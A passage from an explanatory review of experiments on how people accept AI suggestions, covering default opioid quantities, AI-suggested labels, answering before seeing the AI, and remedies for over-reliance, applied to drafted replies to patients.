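Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Baumler and Daumé had participants write again after the suggestions were removed, so their experiments can't show whether writers return to their old style. In the caption experiment, the same people wrote under several conditions. If they had carried their shorter style over to the captions they wrote alone, the measured effect of suggestions would be smaller than the true effect.

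The closest evidence in these papers is about decisions rather than writing. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people decided how much to bid for a rental house with the help of a biased AI system. When the system explained its suggestions, participants' decisions became more biased against Black hosts, but this effect disappeared once the system stopped making suggestions. The effect might last longer in writing, because a writer can remember a useful phrase and reuse it, whereas a bid on one house doesn't help someone decide what to bid on the next.

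Texts written with today's suggestions will remain even if the habit doesn't last, and both papers warn that future models may learn from them and so propose the same phrases and stereotypes with more confidence. Baumler and Daumé add that watermarks, hidden patterns that some developers put into AI output to identify it later, wouldn't solve this because a person wrote the text.

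## Experiments that hold the content fixed and change how it is presented

Baumler and Daumé kept their suggestions in the same place on the screen and changed the content. To find out how much acceptance comes from presentation, researchers have to show people the same content in different ways. The experiments in this section mostly used numbers, labels and diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence about letters and code.

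### Two kinds of draft, shown in two ways

Suppose a hospital prepares a good version of each draft reply and a copy with a planted error, such as the 40 mg dose of lisinopril. For each message, the hospital randomly decides both which version the doctor gets and whether the draft is already in the reply box or appears only if she clicks a button. The hospital would have to use invented patients or have a second clinician check every reply.

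These are invented acceptance rates:

| | Good draft | Flawed draft |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the reply box | 60% | 30% |
| Shown on request | 45% | 15% |

Draft quality adds 30 percentage points to the use rate in both rows, and presentation adds 15 in both columns. An ordinary pilot couldn't measure either effect. If 90% of its drafts were good and all of them were pre-filled, it would yield only an overall use rate of 57%.

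The most important safety question is how much presentation raises acceptance of flawed drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are flawed, doctors would send 15 flawed drafts and 405 good ones if they had to ask for them, and 30 flawed drafts and 540 good ones if the drafts were already there. Pre-filling would therefore double the number of flawed drafts sent but raise the number of good drafts sent by only a third.

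The average effect of presentation can hide whether it mainly increases acceptance of good drafts or flawed ones. Suppose that pre-filling in one tool raises acceptance of good drafts by 25 points and flawed drafts by 5, while in another it raises acceptance of good drafts by 5 points and flawed drafts by 25. The average of the two effects is 15 points in both tools, but pre-filling causes five times as many additional errors in the second.

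The hospital would also have to count the drafts that nobody asked for. If doctors request 60 of 100 good drafts and send 45, they send 75% of the drafts they see. That is a higher share than the 60% for pre-filled drafts, but they send 45 drafts instead of 60. Requested drafts will usually have a higher share sent because doctors ask for help with the messages where they expect it to be useful.

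Showing a draft only on request, rather than pre-filling the reply box, changes two things: some doctors never see the text, and those who do must act to use it. A third arm could show the draft beside an empty reply box, with a button to insert it. Comparing that arm with the pre-filled one would isolate the effect of having the text already in the box.

### Pre-set numbers of opioid tablets

A real-world experiment with hospital order forms tested a simpler default than a draft: the pre-set number of opioid tablets. Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, changed this number in two Californian emergency departments, where it had been 12 at one and 20 at the other. Over five four-week blocks, the researchers randomly varied the setting between 5, 10, 15 and blank. They didn't tell the clinicians,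 who could change the number freely, about the study. Fernandez, in *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*, a news article from the University of California, San Francisco, explains that the blank setting forced clinicians to enter a number themselves.

The 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions. For each additional tablet in the default, they prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), so raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets per prescription. When Montoy and colleagues compared the settings in pairs, clinicians prescribed fewer tablets under the lower default in eight of 15 comparisons and more in one, with no difference in the other six.

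An average increase of 0.19 tablets prescribed per tablet added to the default could come from two kinds of behaviour. If the default rises from 10 to 15, the average prescription rises by about one tablet. One clinician in five may be keeping whatever number is there while the others ignore it, which would be a pure default effect. Or everyone may be changing the number but settling about one tablet higher than they would have with a default of 10, which would be anchoring.

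The before-and-after study *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) suggests that many clinicians keep the default number of tablets. After two emergency departments replaced manual entry with a default of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%.

A randomised trial, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021), found a smaller change. Across 36 clinical sites and 21,331 prescriptions, a default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. The before-and-after result measures a different outcome, because a clinician who moves from 5 tablets to 10 adds to that figure but not to the trial's. Other changes over time may also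 have inflated it. The trial found no significant difference in patients' use of health services.

Removing a default may not undo its effect for everyone. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) used records from 2017 and 2018 to study a Memphis emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets. The average prescription fell from 18.16 to 15.35 tablets. Emergency clinicians and senior surgeons prescribed roughly five or six fewer tablets, while trainee surgeons and surgical advanced practice providers hardly changed the number they prescribed.

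Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had shaped these clinicians' habits, since senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut back. But the study had no comparison group, and opioid prescribing was under growing scrutiny at the time.

These results probably understate the effect of pre-filling a letter in one respect, because a doctor has more reason to keep a draft that takes a minute or more to replace than a number that takes a second to change. They probably overstate it in another, because she may have no firm view on whether a patient needs 10 tablets or 12, but know exactly what she wants to tell him.

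### The same labels, listed or highlighted

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, came closer to comparing two presentations of the same AI output. They asked online workers to label 200 quotes from community discussions about COVID-19 in New York, using 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each quote. One group worked without help, and three groups saw the same labels from GPT-4. Two of these groups saw the labels in a list under the quote, described to one group as "suggested tags" and to the other as "suggested tags from AI". For the third group, the software highlighted the labels among the answer options.

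The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Agreement required | No suggestions | With suggestions, lowest and highest format |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| Four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Showing workers suggested labels affected agreement far more than how the labels were displayed. With highlighted labels, agreement among all five workers was 38%, so highlighting added at most 10 points over a list, while having any suggestions added 20 to 30 points. Schroeder and colleagues report a significant difference between highlighting and no assistance, but they don't report a test of highlighting against the lists.

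The effect on each person is smaller than even those 10 points, because requiring five people to agree magnifies small differences. If workers accepted each label independently and with the same probability, individual acceptance rates of about 78% and 82% would produce full agreement of 28% and 38%. The real labels varied in difficulty, so this is only an illustration.

Highlighting also may not have been a true default. The paper calls the labels "pre-filled" but describes them as coloured highlights, so workers may still have had to click each one. A form with the boxes already ticked might have a stronger effect.

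The experiment also shows how people's acceptance of an AI system's suggestions can make the system look better than it is. Researchers often judge a model by comparing its labels with people's. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The unaided group applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while the group that saw the listed suggestions applied it to 19.

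Some of the additional agreement may be justified, because the codebook was complex and a suggestion could have helped a worker notice an overlooked label. But the task was subjective, so there was no independent answer key for checking how often this happened.

### Answering before seeing the AI

If people are influenced because they see the AI's answer before forming their own, a natural remedy is to have them answer first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's answers along with each image. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

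Radiologists who saw the AI's answers right away agreed with them slightly more often than those who answered first (91% against 89%). Most findings were absent, so overall agreement would have been high either way. When the AI marked a finding as present, those who saw its answers right away reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

The software's threshold for flagging findings allows a better test of presentation. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the software showed a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. A finding that scores 59% is almost as likely to be real as one that scores 60%, so a sudden jump in users' responses at 60% should mostly be due to the triangle.

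| Radiologists who | Reported findings with scores of 55–59% | Reported findings with scores of 60–65% |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answers immediately | 20% | 48% |
| Answered first | 25% | 40% |

The jump was 28 points for radiologists who saw the triangles from the start and 15 points for those who answered first. Those who answered first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, so most of their jump was probably there before they saw any triangles. The 13-point difference is therefore a better estimate of what the triangles added when they were visible from the start. The effect was concentrated in non-urgent findings. The two groups reported marked critical findings about equally often (67% and 65%).

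Fogliato and colleagues also report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, which gives a table much like the hospital example. The table covers only findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most reliable.

| | Radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right | Radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
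| AI's answers shown after their own | 94% | 66% |

Showing the AI's output early helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, which is the pattern anchoring would produce. But the differences are small, and with so few radiologists the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with lay people. One found that answering first improved predictions marginally, and the other found no difference.

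Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it. This protected them from its mistakes, but they also gained little from a system that was more accurate than they were (94% against 90% over all findings).

People with less expertise switch answers much more readily. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They switched in 32.72% of trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, compared with 3.97% of trials in a separate experiment with no partner.

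Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because participants who had barely seen the faces had good reason to give the AI's answer some weight. The AI was about 66% accurate, compared with 63% for the people whose judgements had trained it. The radiologists reading dog images had years of training and could study each image for as long as they liked, which may explain why they switched much less often.

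The bigger problem for this remedy is that people's first answers changed too. The AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time, although only half the sets of faces were sadder. Before they used the AI, participants chose "more sad" in 49.9% of trials. With the AI, this rose to 50.7% of their first answers in the opening block and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they had apparently learned its bias from earlier trials.

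A doctor who uses drafts every day could be affected in the same way. If the drafts regularly recommend waiting, she may start to recommend waiting even in replies she writes before seeing a draft. Requiring her to answer first would then protect her less over time, and her agreement with the draft would look reassuring even though earlier drafts had influenced her answer.

### Practice without the AI

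Another idea is to let people work alone before they get an AI assistant, so that they know what a good answer looks like. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They asked 197 people to sort invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI's label appeared above each sample and was usually right, but it was always wrong for samples with a particular 40/60 mixture of the two colours.

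Half the participants sorted 40 samples alone and then 40 with the AI. The others did the reverse. These are the error rates for the samples on which the AI was always wrong:

| Order | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Participants who had just shown that they could do the task made as many errors with the AI as those who had started with it, so practice did not visibly reduce errors. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the evidence against the AI's label was on the screen and those who had practiced had used such evidence correctly minutes earlier.

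Participants probably differed widely in how often they followed the AI. The standard deviation for the group that switched to the AI was 41 percentage points around a mean of 37%, which suggests that some followed it almost every time and others almost never. Noticing mistakes in the AI's recommendations wasn't enough to stop participants from following them. Across both groups, 80.7% said they had detected some.

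Participants also kept making the errors after the AI was removed. In the group that started with the AI, the error rate without it was 33%, not significantly lower than in the last samples with its help. In the second experiment, the equivalent rate fell from 35% to 18%, still well above the 5% among people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned a new rule for sorting the samples. In the rental experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the bias disappeared when the suggestions were removed.

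The task was artificial, and the answers had no consequences. Still, the result suggests that if hospitals had trainees write their own replies for a month before giving them drafts, the trainees could learn a good deal about writing to patients without getting any better at resisting a bad draft.

### On request, after an answer or after a wait

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three remedies using a simulated AI. They recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and included 199 in the analysis. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI recommended replacements and explained them, but it failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

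For some participants, the suggestion appeared immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The other designs made them do something first:

- In one, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- In another, they gave their own answer before the suggestion appeared and could then change it.
- In a third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

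When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time if the suggestion appeared immediately and 48% of the time with one of the remedies. The three remedies didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a button to a delay, though it may have been too small to detect a difference.

The next table shows how often people chose the correct ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues report the figures for questions with wrong suggestions and for all questions together. The column for right suggestions is estimated from those two figures, given that three of every 12 scored questions had a wrong suggestion.

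| | Correct when the AI was right (estimated) | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three remedies | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct answers from 49% to 8%, and the remedies raised it to 27%. The remedies didn't improve overall accuracy, so people using them must have done slightly worse when the suggestions were right.

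This experiment is the closest of the group to the hospital example, because it presented the same right and wrong suggestions under different designs. But its figures combine the three remedies, so they don't isolate the effect of showing suggestions on request. Participants also chose from a list of about ten ingredients and couldn't accept part of an ingredient, whereas a doctor can accept part of a draft.

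### Telling writers about the AI's values

A milder remedy keeps the suggestions in place but changes what people know about them. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted Agarwal and colleagues' experiment and ran it with 149 Indian and American participants. Everyone wrote two short texts with grey inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how much importance it placed on family, religion and work. The researchers derived these values by repeatedly asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international values survey.

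AI wrote 36.4% of the average text when people saw no charts. It wrote 23.8% when people saw the charts and answered the survey about their own values only after writing. Two other groups answered the survey before writing. One then saw the same charts, and the other saw the AI's values next to their own. Neither relied on the AI significantly less than the group without charts. On average, the three groups relied on the AI 20% less, in relative terms, than the group without charts.

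Gao and colleagues had expected a direct comparison with people's own values to work best, so the result is a little puzzling. It's also less certain than it looks, because the significance test treats the 158 texts as independent, although 79 people wrote two each. The one significant reduction might not remain significant in a test that accounted for this.

The acceptance rate was 8.7% without the charts and between 6.5% and 7.7% with them, and none of these differences was significant. A company tracking only this rate would have missed most of the change in who wrote the text.

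The charts didn't help people identify bad suggestions, since most suggestions were neutral on the values shown. If the effect is real, the charts probably made people more inclined to write for themselves in general. That could be useful for a personal story about a festival, but a doctor who became equally wary of every sentence would discard good advice as well as bad. Warnings also didn't reliably change behaviour in the follow-up experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so a one-off notice is probably a weak remedy.

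### Good advice lost, time and annoyance

Any remedy that makes people rely less on AI will cost them some good advice unless it also helps them tell good from bad. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let w be the share of suggestions that are wrong, g the gain in accuracy on those, and l the loss on the others. The remedy raises overall accuracy if:

$$w > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

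In the meal experiment, the remedies raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, so they would improve accuracy overall only if more than roughly a fifth of suggestions were wrong. In the dog radiology experiment, the gain was 4 points and the loss was 2, which puts the threshold at a third. Both thresholds are rough because they depend on small differences that weren't all statistically significant. But they suggest that making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion could easily reduce accuracy when the AI is usually right.

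The formula weights all mistakes equally, which is wrong for most medical messages. If following a bad suggestion does ten times as much harm as losing a good one, g counts ten times as much, and the threshold in the meal experiment falls from about 21% to under 3%. A hospital might therefore reasonably use a remedy for messages about chest pain but not for appointment requests.

The time people would lose waiting for suggestions depends mainly on how many they see. The average developer in the study by Ziegler and colleagues saw 1,872 completions in four weeks, so a 30-second wait for each would add up to more than 15 hours and make the tool impractical. The average clinician at Stanford had a draft available for about 59 replies in five weeks, so the same wait would total about half an hour. Hiding the draft while clinicians read might add almost no time, since those at Groningen already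 spent a median of 34 seconds reading before they started a blank reply.

Giving their own answer first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists reading dog images either. Those who answered first took a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for those who saw the AI's answers immediately. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real delay.

People don't much like these designs. In the meal experiment, participants rated them as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, though not significantly so. The people who trusted and liked a design most tended to do worst when its suggestions were wrong. The radiologists who answered first also found the AI less useful and were less likely to think it made them faster or more confident.

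A remedy that works will lower the acceptance of bad suggestions, and usually of some good ones. The product will then look worse on a dashboard that tracks acceptance and user satisfaction, which gives companies an incentive not to adopt the remedy.

The remedies may help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the remedies raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second increase wasn't statistically significant. However, both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for a difference is mixed.

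Answering first has a more basic drawback for writing, because a doctor who has to write her whole reply before seeing the AI draft no longer needs the draft. Writing first also wouldn't guarantee that she kept her own version. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers usually preferred the AI's paragraph to the one they had already written.

A lighter version might ask the doctor for only the most important decision. Before the draft appears, she could take a few seconds to choose between "come in today", "come in this week" and "no visit needed". The software could then warn her if the reply she is about to send contradicts that choice. This would address mistakes about urgency, the most common kind of dangerous flaw in the Boston drafts. It wouldn't catch a wrong dose, because her choice would cover only urgency.
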